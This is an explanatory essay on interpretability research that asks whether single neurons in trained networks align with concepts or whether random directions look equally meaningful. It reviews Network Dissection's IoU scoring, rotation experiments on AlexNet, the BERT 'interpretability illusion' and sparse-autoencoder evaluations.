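# Are interpretable neurons special, or would any direction in a network's representation look meaningful?

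## The two hypotheses and how a concept detector is scored

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a place, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units (also called neurons), and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights in these computations until the outputs are right, but it does not specify what any unit in the middle layers should measure. Still, when researchers collect the images on which a unit is most active, they often find that the images have something obvious in common. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) opens with a unit for bicycle wheels in a network that classifies objects, a unit for people in a network that generates video, and a unit for table lamps in a network that classifies places,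 which had been given no labels for lamps.

Training may have aligned the lamp unit with lamps, in which case single units are natural things to study. Or the network's internal representation may contain so many recognisable patterns that almost any quantity computed from it would look like a detector of something, and units get attention only because the software prints them out. Bau and colleagues say on their project page that either the units reflect a special alignment or the interpretations are "a chimera". The question is still open. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) calls it a fundamental question in both neuroscience and artificial intelligence whether individual neurons correspond to single concepts, as the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience would.

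### Units, directions and bases

Suppose that a layer has three units. Its response to an input is then a list of three numbers, and the list fixes a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per unit. This is the layer's representation space. AlexNet, the image classifier on which Bau and colleagues did their central experiment, has 256 units in its fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, so the space there has 256 dimensions. (In a convolutional network a unit is a channel: one filter, which the network applies at every position in the image. At conv5 each unit therefore produces a coarse map of 13 by 13 activations, and each position on the map supplies one point in the space.)

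A direction in this space assigns a weight to each unit, and reading the layer along that direction means computing the weighted sum of the units' activations. A single unit is the special case with one non-zero weight. The axes of the individual units make up the neuron basis, but any full set of mutually perpendicular directions works as a coordinate system, and changing from one such set to another is a rotation.

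Take three image patches, showing a lamp, a face and some grass, and three units that separate them perfectly. Then read the same activations along three new axes:

- A = ⅔ unit 1 + ⅔ unit 2 + ⅓ unit 3
- B = −⅔ unit 1 + ⅓ unit 2 + ⅔ unit 3
- C = ⅓ unit 1 − ⅔ unit 2 + ⅔ unit 3

| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Axis A | Axis B | Axis C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
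| Face | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The rotation loses no information. The combination ⅔A − ⅔B + ⅓C gives back the activation of unit 1, and similar sums recover the other two, so a later layer could undo the rotation. But a person would find only one usable label for the three axes, whereas each of the three units had its own. Axis A responds equally to lamps and faces. Axes B and C both respond most to grass, so anyone who inspected only their strongest responses would call each of them a grass detector and miss the weaker responses to faces and lamps.

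This example was constructed so that the three units are easy to interpret and directions A, B and C are not. It could just as easily have been constructed the other way around.

### How Network Dissection scores a unit

To test which of the two hypotheses holds for real networks, we need a rule for when a unit detects a concept. Bau and colleagues borrowed theirs from image segmentation. They treated each unit as a program for marking the pixels that show a given concept and measured how well it marked them.

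The concepts come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which the researchers built from five existing image collections. It has six categories of labels: 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376, but Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give the total as 1,197 concepts in the group's longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. Words that belong to two categories, such as "skyscraper", which is both an object and a scene, may explain the difference. Most labels trace the concept pixel by pixel, while scene and texture labels cover whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as cat, leg and black. The researchers merged synonyms, removed 29 words that were too general, such as "machine" for a car, and kept only labels with at least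 ten images. Coverage is still very uneven, with an average of 38 images per scene label and 59,250 per colour label.

The network then processes every Broden image, with no further training. For each unit, the researchers pool the activations from all positions in all images and find the level that only the top 0.5% exceed. Each unit has its own threshold, so every unit counts as active at the same small share of positions, however large or small its activations run. Next they enlarge the unit's coarse map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring points smoothly, and they mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. This gives a mask *M* for the unit, which they lay over the mask *L* of pixels that carry the concept's label. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

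IoU = (pixels in both *M* and *L*) ÷ (pixels in *M*, in *L* or in both)

Both totals are sums over the whole dataset rather than over each image. They exclude images with no label in the concept's category, so images without texture labels don't lower the score of a unit that detects stripes.

Suppose a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels, a concept covers 1% of them, and the two overlap on 0.1%. The union is 0.5 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.4%, so the IoU is 0.1 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.07. Perfect agreement would score 1. The unit counts as a concept detector because Bau and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.04, even though four-fifths of its active area shows something else and it misses nine-tenths of the concept. The overlap is still twenty times what two unrelated masks of those sizes would share.

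Part of the reason for such low scores is arithmetic. A unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels cannot cover a concept that fills 1% of them, so even a flawless unit would stop at 0.5. For a concept that fills an eighth of all pixels the ceiling is 0.04, which means that no unit active at that rate could pass. (In practice the ceiling shifts somewhat, since a unit may be active more often in the images that enter the sum.)

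Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many units qualify but leave the ranking of networks stable. The 0.5% activation level affects the labels more. When Zhou and colleagues loosened it, more units got generic labels such as colours and textures. One unit is selective for paintings and another for horses at the strict level, but both match "brown" best at a looser one. A Network Dissection label therefore describes a unit's strongest activations, and the unit may behave quite differently at weaker ones.

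IoU penalises both labels that are too narrow and labels that are too broad, which simpler measures of fit can fail to do. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a unit that is active on all pets, both dogs and cats, and on nothing else. If the score were the share of the concept's examples on which the unit is active, "dog" would score as high as "pet". If it were the share of the unit's active examples that fit the label, "animal" would score as high as "pet". With IoU, only "pet" scores 1. But IoU can miss a concept that strongly activates a unit. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a unit in ResNet18, a later image network, for which "ocean" has an IoU of 0 although ocean scenes are among the images that activate the unit most.

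A unit can score above 0.04 for several concepts, but Network Dissection keeps only the highest-scoring one. This makes counting easy but hides polysemanticity, the tendency of one neuron to respond strongly to several distinct concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives polysemanticity as a main reason researchers have moved on from single neurons.

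To summarise a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count its unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a unit-by-unit listing of conv5 from the laboratory where the method originated, has 99 detectors but only 61 unique ones, because some units match the same concept. Six of the detectors are for trees and five are for grass. Only 17 of the 99 reach an IoU of 0.10. The best is a car unit at 0.19, and the layer's one lamp unit falls just short of the cut-off. Duplication is heavier in MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a listing for the third convolutional layer, where ten units share the label "grid" and nine share "grass". Counting unique detectors sensibly avoids rewarding a layer for such duplicates. However, it also makes the score depend on variety,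 so a rotation could lower the score by making the axes more alike, as axes B and C were above, without making each axis harder to label.

### What human raters made of the labels

An automatic label is of little use if people looking at the same unit would reject it. The researchers therefore compared automatic labels with human judgments on AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. Their baseline came from an earlier study in which three people wrote short phrases describing the image patches that most activated a unit. The unit counted as interpretable if other raters judged the chosen phrase valid. At conv5, 194 of the 256 units met this standard.

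For those units, raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw 15 images with the active patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Zhou and colleagues mixed the human phrases with the automatic labels without telling the raters which was which. At conv5, the raters accepted 71% of the Network Dissection labels and 91% of the human phrases. At the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attributed to Broden's limited set of low-level concepts.

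Raters' acceptance of the automatic labels varied widely by concept type. For the 114 object units at conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human ones. For the 23 texture units, they accepted 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human ones. The automatic labels did slightly better than the human ones for the 21 scene units (86% against 81%). A count of unique detectors that consists largely of textures is therefore less trustworthy than one made up of objects.

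The check also covers only units that people had already found interpretable, so it doesn't measure how often the method confidently labels a unit that people find meaningless. The raters saw only the patches where each unit was most active, so their agreement is evidence that the label describes those patches, but little evidence about the rest of the unit's behaviour.

### The two hypotheses

In 2017, Bau and colleagues stated Hypothesis 1 as "interpretable concepts appear in most directions in representation space". If so, a projection onto any direction could reveal a concept, and the labels of single units may not be a meaningful way to understand the network. Zhou and colleagues later described interpretability under this hypothesis as "a generic property of typical directions of representational space", and they replaced "could reveal" with "would typically reveal". The new wording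 is an improvement because nearly any result is compatible with a claim about what directions *could* reveal. Both papers treat Hypothesis 1 as the default because earlier work had found no difference in interpretability between single high-level units and random combinations of them.

Under Hypothesis 2, whose wording did not change, few directions match a recognisable concept, and single units are among them because "learning converges to a special basis that aligns explanatory factors with individual units". The explanatory factors are the separate things that vary from image to image, such as whether there is a lamp in the room. If this hypothesis is right, the neuron basis is a decomposition that the network has learned, and a researcher who interprets it unit by unit is studying real structure in the network.

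Rotating the representation can distinguish the two hypotheses. If *f*(*x*) is the output of conv5 on an image *x*, and *Q* is a random rotation of the 256-dimensional space, then *Qf*(*x*) is the same output read along 256 new axes. The researchers can score these axes the same way they scored the units. If *g* is the rest of the network and *Q*ᵀ is the reverse rotation, then *g*(*Q*ᵀ*Qf*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)). A network that undoes the rotation therefore classifies every image as before, so a change in the interpretability score cannot come from a change in accuracy. Under hypothesis 1, the particular concepts detected should change, but their number should stay about the same. Under hypothesis 2, the number should fall, and in the 2017 experiment it fell by 80%.

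A third possibility is that concepts lie along directions that training has fixed but that run between the unit axes, each spread over many units. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and the entries of learned dictionaries of directions as candidates for the interpretable unit. One reason to consider such directions is that a layer cannot give every concept its own perpendicular axis if there are more independent concepts than neurons, as *In Search of Grandmother Cells* notes. A random rotation is a weak test of this third view because it compares the unit axes with random axes, and the learned directions might coincide with neither. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not identify a group of units that jointly represents one concept.

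### What "common" and "meaningful" can mean

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from people using the same words for different comparisons. The claim that interpretable directions are common may be about a single trained network. Testing it then means comparing the network's units with random directions in the same layer, which the rotation provides. But the claim may instead be that interpretable units are common in untrained networks, and testing that requires a second network with random weights. The two tests can give different answers. If nearly every direction in a trained network were interpretable and none in an untrained one were, training would matter a great deal and the choice of axes very little. If an untrained network had interpretable units that disappeared under rotation, the axes would be special for a reason other than learning. Hypothesis 2 combines a claim about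 axes with a claim about learning, and rotating a trained network tests only the claim about axes.

A more recent version of the claim concerns sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation of the main network from a few of them. Here "common" means that a dictionary of random directions would look about as interpretable as a learned one. Evidence for that would count against the dictionary's training procedure but would not settle whether the units of the main network are special.

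"Meaningful" also has two senses. A unit can be meaningful because a label predicts when it is active, or because the network uses it as a variable, so that changing its activation changes the output in a way related to the concept. Barez and colleagues require both of a feature, whose activation must be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the concept. Their example is a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher turns it up or down. Network Dissection measures only how well the label fits. It runs images through the network and compares masks, without altering any unit to see how the output changes.

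A direction can be meaningful in one sense without being meaningful in the other. In the three-unit example, axis B would get the label "grass" from its strongest responses even if every later computation used units 1, 2 and 3 separately and never formed the sum that defines B. Conversely, a network might rely on a unit that Broden has no label for. Zhou and colleagues mention the corner of a room as a concept that their method would miss, and a scene classifier could well use it.

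## The case that interpretable directions are common

Hypothesis 1 became the default because of an experiment in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). To find the images that most activate a unit, researchers ranked images *x* by the inner product ⟨*f*(*x*), *e*⟩, where *f*(*x*) is the layer's output and *e* is a vector with a 1 in the chosen unit's place and zeros elsewhere. The same method works with any other vector. Szegedy and colleagues replaced *e* with a random direction *v* and looked at which images ranked highest.

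They tried this on AlexNet and on a convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit. They concluded that in the high layers "it is the space, rather than the individual units, that contains the semantic information". If they are right, anyone who names a unit after its top images could name a random mixture of units the same way.

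The evidence was thin for such a broad conclusion. Szegedy and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, using only the images at the top of each ranking. Even if units were coherent much more often than random directions, a few good examples of each would look alike. They also acknowledged that such an analysis does not explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

### Units and random directions in BERT

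Eight years later, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) made the comparison with blinded annotators and a control group in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model that turns text into vectors. They represented each sentence by BERT's final-layer output at the marker that opens every input, a standard way to get one vector for a whole sentence. Each sentence became a point in a 768-dimensional space, with one dimension per unit. They processed 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of English Wikipedia, and online novels.

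Annotators read sets of ten sentences, each drawn from a single source. Some sets held the ten highest-scoring sentences for a randomly chosen unit or a random direction, and others were random draws. The annotators noted any property that several sentences in a set shared, such as a topic, a phrase or merely a similar length. They knew the source but not which kind of set they were reading. Two people annotated each set.

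| Origin of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a unit's ranking | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top of a random direction's ranking | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns were also about equally strong. When annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for units and 6.9 for random directions, compared with about 5 for random draws.

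This is much better evidence than the 2013 comparison, because the random draws show that the annotators did not find patterns in just anything. But the samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that Bolukbasi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Based on the counts, the 95% margin on the difference between units and random directions is roughly plus or minus 20 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for units. Results also varied by source. In the novels, both annotators found a pattern in only three of six sets for units and two of six for random directions.

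The "illusion" in the title appeared when the researchers looked at the same unit on text from several sources. On Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported events, including talks about a new football stadium and an air battle in 1940. In the novels, characters were taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Each list suggests an obvious label, but the labels are unrelated. Across the four sources, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

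This result is a problem for both Hypothesis 1 and Hypothesis 2. Random directions looked just as meaningful as single units, which supports the claim that single units are not special. But if changing the source can turn a song detector into a date detector, it's doubtful that either label names a concept the direction encodes. The result fits a weaker version of Hypothesis 1, in which most directions *look* interpretable when people inspect the top of a ranking.

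Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations for the illusion. First, each source occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the highest-scoring sentences from Quora and from the novels come from different regions even when the direction is the same. A simple linear classifier could tell the sources apart with high accuracy from the vectors alone. Second, BERT places similar sentences near each other, so any small neighbourhood has a theme. Third, some people see patterns very readily. The six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

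To test whether neighbourhoods explain the patterns, the researchers compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each of those sentences to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top ten are simply a group of neighbours, the two sets of distances should overlap. The overlap score averaged 0.026 for directions that annotators had found meaningful and 0.010 for the others (p = 0.0004), but the difference was statistically significant at the 0.05 level in only two of the four sources taken separately. This links the patterns to local neighbourhoods but doesn't establish how much of the effect neighbourhoods explain.

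The same study found evidence that some directions are meaningful throughout the space. The researchers sorted each source's sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and counted how often a given word occurred in each group. Within a single source, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across all five groups for 23% to 30% of the unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend appeared in all four sources for 1.9% of the pairs, far more than independent coincidences would produce. The words that showed these trends most often were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "was". Bolukbasi and colleagues don't report the same count for random directions, which would have shown whether units have an advantage that isn't visible in the top ten sentences.

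### Why almost any direction can look coherent

A simple model makes the explanation from neighbourhoods exact. Suppose a layer places inputs of similar meaning close together, forming 1,000 clusters of 100 inputs each in its representation space. One cluster might contain census figures and another questions about song lyrics. We then choose a random direction and score every input along it. An input's score is the score of its cluster's centre plus the input's own deviation from that centre. If the centres are scattered with no preferred orientation, their scores behave like 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution, which we can scale to have a standard deviation of 1.

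Most of the 1,000 centres score close to zero, and only about 23 exceed 2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.2, and the second largest about 2.9. If every input sat exactly at the centre of its cluster, the 100 highest-scoring inputs would all come from one cluster. Anyone who read the top ten would find, say, ten sentences of census figures and conclude that the direction detects census figures. The same would happen with nearly any other direction, because the top inputs would all come from whichever cluster lay furthest along it.

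Real clusters have some width. Let *w* be the standard deviation of inputs around their centre, measured along the direction on the same scale. Among 100 standard normal draws, the largest averages 2.5 and the tenth largest 1.3. The tenth-best member of the leading cluster therefore scores about 3.2 + 1.3*w*, and the best member of the runner-up scores about 2.9 + 2.5*w*. The leading cluster keeps all ten places if

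3.2 + 1.3*w* > 2.9 + 2.5*w*, which means *w* < 0.25.

So the inputs of a cluster have to be about four times as tightly packed as the centres themselves. This estimate uses averages. The gap between the two leading centres averages about 0.3, but it varies between directions and is below 0.2 roughly half the time. A stray input from the third or fourth cluster can also reach the top. Allowing for both, a rough calculation gives the leading cluster all ten places in about a third of random directions when *w* is 0.25, and in about two-thirds when *w* is 0.1.

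However, a pattern can be recognisable even if not all of the top ten inputs fit it. Bolukbasi and colleagues required only three matching sentences. If the top ten come from four or fewer clusters, at least one cluster must supply three or more, so the clusters can be considerably wider than 0.25 before the patterns disappear. When *w* is 1, inputs lie as far from their cluster's centre as the centres lie from the overall average, and the patterns disappear because the leading cluster supplies only about two of the ten.

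This argument is the strongest support for Hypothesis 1 because it applies equally to units and random directions. If the layer groups similar inputs together, the top inputs for almost any direction will come from a group that a person can name. A unit will therefore have coherent top inputs even if training did nothing to align it with a concept.

The model treats all clusters as equally far out, but distances in BERT's space vary more. The most distant 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the places in the units' top tens. One question, about a lyric in a Dr. Dre song, appeared in the top tens of 56 units. Distant points rank near the top along many directions at once, so the same few points can give different units the same label. But outliers don't fully explain the illusion, since Bolukbasi and colleagues still found it after removing the most distant 10% of sentences.

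*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) partly tests the role of clusters in an image network. The researchers divided the activations of an early, 256-unit layer of ResNet50 into clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm, and used the clusters to define new directions. For each unit and each new direction, they used a second image network to measure how similar the five highest-scoring images were to one another. The cluster directions had more similar top images than the units did, even when built only from units with below-average similarity scores.

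The cluster argument predicts this result, but the result is close to true by construction, since a direction aimed at a cluster will tend to collect that cluster's members. It also doesn't show how a *random* direction would have done. The similarity measure is only a rough stand-in for human judgment. Klindt and colleagues checked it against people's ability to pick which of two images activates a unit. They had this human data only for units, and the measure agreed with it reasonably well in the early layers of ResNet50 but not in the later ones.

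### Further down the ranking

A direction's ten highest-scoring sentences can share a topic almost regardless of what the rest of its range contains. In the model with 1,000 clusters, the direction with census figures at the top has the second-highest-scoring cluster next, and that cluster has no reason to resemble the first. About 160 of the cluster centres score above 1. A true census detector could have the same top ten sentences as this random direction, but it would be nearly inactive on everything except census figures, while the random direction's scores fall gradually from one unrelated topic to the next.

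Network Dissection uses a larger set of top activations, the top 0.5%, which would be 500 of the model's 100,000 inputs, or about five whole clusters. If the clusters were narrow, the leading one would fill a fifth of that set, giving an IoU of 0.2, five times the cut-off for a concept detector. Random directions in such a layer would therefore pass the test easily if the clusters matched concepts in Broden. In AlexNet, however, rotation removed most of the unique detectors, so either conv5 doesn't consist of such narrow clusters or its clusters don't match Broden's concepts.

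Zhou and colleagues searched their rotated axes for the best detector of heads. Its top image patches look highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single unit for heads. Someone who saw only the top patches, as in 2013, could easily have judged the two equally good head detectors.

The same criticism applies to units. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a unit's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect on the network, and that lower activations often come from very different inputs. If so, the highest activations are a poor guide to what a unit does, and units and random directions may look equally interpretable there only because researchers are comparing them at the least informative activation levels.

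### Automated ratings and current models

Automated scoring can cover more of the range. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied a procedure from OpenAI to directions in small language models, mainly Pythia-70M. They gave GPT-4 five passages that strongly activated a direction and asked for a short explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the activation at each word in ten other passages, five with high activations and five drawn at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

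By this measure, single units in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, were no more interpretable than random directions. Both scored below the directions that the researchers' sparse autoencoders had learned, especially in the early layers. Every kind of direction scored markedly lower when the test used only random passages, which would be expected if explanations fit the strongest activations best. Cunningham and colleagues caution that small random samples contain few strong activations and so understate the true fit.

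The tie is evidence for Hypothesis 1, but someone who thinks individual units are special might also expect a tie in the residual stream. Layers read from and write to the stream through weighted sums, which can mix its coordinates freely, so there is little reason for a concept to align with a single coordinate. The BERT vectors come from a similar running total. Extending either result to layers such as AlexNet's conv5 would be risky, because those layers apply an activation function to each unit separately.

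Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that OpenAI's original study also searched for better directions. OpenAI's researchers started with random directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation more closely, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's units. A search from a random start can therefore find well-explained directions away from the unit axes. That doesn't make them common, because an optimiser can find directions that would almost never turn up in a random sample. To support Hypothesis 1, the random directions would have to score about as well as units *before* the adjustment, and Atkinson and Feucht don't report those scores.

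Direct comparisons between units and random directions are hard to find in work on current models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared units with sparse autoencoders and found that a circuit of about 100 units was enough to control a language model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. This shows that units can be useful for tracing a computation, but not how much worse random axes would have been. The closest recent parallel compares whole dictionaries of directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) reports that partly random dictionaries nearly match trained ones on interpretability, at 0.87 against 0.90.

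In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and Goetschalckx (2026) collected more than 15,000 responses from people about features of six vision transformers, a newer type of image network, to rank the models by interpretability. Large general-purpose models were consistently less interpretable than models of the same size trained on labelled images. One of the study's tasks would also test Hypothesis 1 well. It asks people to predict *where* in a new image a feature will be active, which is much harder to do if the feature's ten top images only resemble each other by chance. Running random directions through that task, alongside units from the same layers, would be a far better version of the 2013 experiment.

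Random directions did badly on a different test. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) intervened on features of a language model and scored how well an explanation accounted for the change in the output. The effects of features learned by a sparse autoencoder became easier to explain in later layers, but the effects of random directions remained uninterpretable even there.

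## The case that interpretable units are unusual and learned

Szegedy and colleagues found units and random directions equally coherent when they looked at the top images for each. Four years later, Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison with Network Dissection, which uses images much further down the ranking, and found the units clearly more interpretable. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still cites the older result as a challenge to the idea that neurons form a "privileged basis", meaning that concepts are more likely to lie along the unit axes than along arbitrary directions. The case for Hypothesis 2 therefore depends heavily on how much the rotation experiment proves.

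### Rotating conv5

Bau and colleagues worked with the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205. To choose 256 new axes at random, with every orientation equally likely, they filled a 256-by-256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and applied the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which turns the columns into mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1. The result, *Q*, is a uniform draw from SO(256), the set of all rotations of 256-dimensional space. The original random matrix would also have mixed the units, but it would have stretched some directions and almost flattened others, whereas a rotation preserves every distance and angle.

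At each position in conv5's map, the rotation *Q* turns the 256 activations into 256 weighted sums. Each new axis therefore has its own map, which Network Dissection can score the same way it scores a unit's map. After the rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors.

The researchers also rotated the axes part of the way. A rotation of 256-dimensional space consists of separate turns in 128 planes, each through its own angle, and the partial rotation *Q*^α turns every plane through a fraction α of its angle. In a random rotation the angles range evenly from 0° to 180°. From this we can calculate how much weight each new axis keeps, on average, on the unit it started from, which is sin(πα) ÷ πα:

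| α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the original unit | 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.23 | about 0 |

Bau and colleagues found that the number of unique detectors decreased as they applied larger rotations.

### Accuracy with a rotated layer

As shown earlier, a network that receives the rotated output *r* = *Qf*(*x*) and undoes the rotation, *g*′(*r*) = *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*), classifies every image as the original does. So an equally accurate network with a rotated layer exists, but training might not find it.

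Zhou and colleagues therefore tried training a network on a rotated representation. They started with an AlexNet that classified scenes from Places365, a newer dataset, with 50.3% accuracy. They froze everything up to pool5, the step that shrinks conv5's maps, and retrained the three layers above it from random weights. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with pool5 unchanged and to 51.7% with a random rotation inserted after it.

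The near-tie is to be expected, because the next layer can absorb the rotation into its weights. That layer starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix *W*. If *W* suits the original input, *WQ*ᵀ suits the rotated one equally well, because *WQ*ᵀ*Q* = *W*.

In the retraining experiment, the later layers did just as well with the concepts mixed together. This rules out the simplest explanation for Hypothesis 2, that training gives concepts their own units because the later layers require them in that form. If training does align concepts with units, it must do so for another reason, perhaps related to how the network computes conv5.

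### Why mixing units lowers the count

Suppose two units have activations that never go below zero. Unit 1 is active wherever there is a lamp and nowhere else, and unit 2 does the same for faces. Each concept fills 0.25% of all positions, and no position shows both. Activations range from weak to strong, with the same distribution for both concepts. If we mark the 0.25% of positions where unit 1 is most active, we mark every lamp and nothing else, so unit 1 has an IoU of 1 for lamps. Likewise, unit 2 has an IoU of 1 for faces.

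Rotating the two axes by 45° gives a sum and a difference:

- S = (unit 1 + unit 2) ÷ √2
- D = (unit 1 − unit 2) ÷ √2

The rotation turns two perfect detectors into a poor one, S, and a perfect one, D. S responds to lamps and faces alike, so its strongest 0.25% of positions are the stronger half of the lamps and the stronger half of the faces. For lamps, the overlap is 0.125% and the union 0.375%, so the IoU is only 1/3. The same is true for faces. D is positive on lamps, negative on faces and zero everywhere else, so its strongest 0.25% are exactly the lamps and its IoU for lamps is still 1. D separates out the faces equally well at its negative end, but Network Dissection scores only the positive end.

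Scores fall much further with 256 units, each with its own concept under the same conditions. A random axis then gives each unit a weight of around 1/16 in size, positive or negative, and the largest positive weight is typically about 0.18. If activations within a concept follow an exponential distribution, in which weak activations are common and strong ones rare, a rough calculation shows that only 0.25% of positions on the axis exceed 0.38 times a unit's average activation on its own concept. The concept with the largest weight passes this level only where its unit is at least 0.38 ÷ 0.18 = 2.1 times as active as usual, which is about 12% of the time. Some 40 other concepts fill the rest of the marked area. The overlap is therefore about 0.03% of positions and the union about 0.47%, so the best IoU on this axis is about 0.06, compared with 1 for each original unit.

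Real units start with lower scores. The best unit in the conv5 listing described earlier had an IoU of 0.19, so mixing only has to reduce scores by a factor of five to push every unit below the 0.04 cut-off.

The result depends on the activations varying in strength. If every lamp activated unit 1 equally, and likewise for the other concepts, the strongest positions on a random axis would all belong to the concept with the largest weight, and the axis would detect that concept perfectly. The best argument for Hypothesis 1 relied on a tightly clustered layer like this. Even there, the count of *unique* detectors would fall, because several axes would detect the same concept. If 256 axes each detect one of 256 concepts at random, they cover only about 162 of them, so the count could drop by 37% without any axis becoming harder to interpret. Duplication alone can't explain a drop of 80%, but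 it may well explain part of it.

The model also explains why a mixed axis can look good in its top images, as the rotated head detector did. Broden's more than 60,000 images give conv5 about ten million positions. In the model, the concept with the largest weight fills only 12% of the 25,000 positions that an axis marks, but with typical weights it fills about nine of the strongest fifteen. For most of the five concepts that Zhou and colleagues compared, however, the best unit's top patches were also better than those of the best rotated axis.

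### Is one rotation enough?

In a class presentation at the University of Texas, Crosley and Goo (2017) objected that the result depends on which rotation is drawn. They pointed out that a 90° rotation between two axes leaves the number of unique detectors unchanged, and asked for repeated runs with means and standard deviations.

Their example is slightly off, because a 90° rotation also flips the sign of one of the two units, but some rotations do only renumber the units. A random draw is extremely unlikely to come near such a rotation. The largest of the 65,536 weights in *Q* is typically about 0.28, so no new axis closely resembles any single unit. Even a single draw also supplies 256 random directions.

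Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet, a collection of labelled object photographs. The number of unique detectors dropped in both. The Places365 network lost more, which they attribute to it having started with more interpretable units. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) also reports a decline under rotation in a standard ResNet-50, so the effect isn't limited to AlexNet.

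Crosley and Goo also ran a different test, using principal component analysis. For a given concept, they collected a layer's activations, standardised each unit, and found the directions along which the activations varied most. If a single unit represents the concept, the main direction should lie close to that unit's axis. Unit 502 stood out for birds but not for other concepts, and no unit stood out for trains. They called the outcome mixed. Two concepts are too few to support a general conclusion, and the direction along which images of trains vary most may not be the one that separates trains from everything else.

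### What the score leaves out

The count covers only concepts in Broden, so it misses both units and rotated axes that detect something recognisable but unlabelled. This biases the comparison towards units only if rotated axes detect unlabelled concepts more often than units do. They might, because the labels name things that people find worth naming, and a network trained on human scene categories may have units for the same things. A mixture of units might instead detect an unnamed but visible combination, such as curved edges against a bright background. Human raters could check this by describing in their own words what the rotated axes detect, but the raters who checked Network Dissection's labels saw only units.

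Zhou and colleagues mention a related problem with narrow concepts. A unit for the legs of wooden stools would overlap so little with "chair" that it might miss the cut-off. They therefore probably undercount the interpretable units. If so, the real gap between units and rotated axes could be larger or smaller than 80%, depending on whether the cut-off excludes a larger share of the interpretable units or of the interpretable axes.

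Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) raise a more serious concern about what the units detect. They took units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in two later image networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and tested them as classifiers. The units missed many images of their object, responded to many images without it, or both. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) accordingly credits Bau and colleagues with showing only "selectivity", meaning that some units' responses differ systematically for some classes of object.

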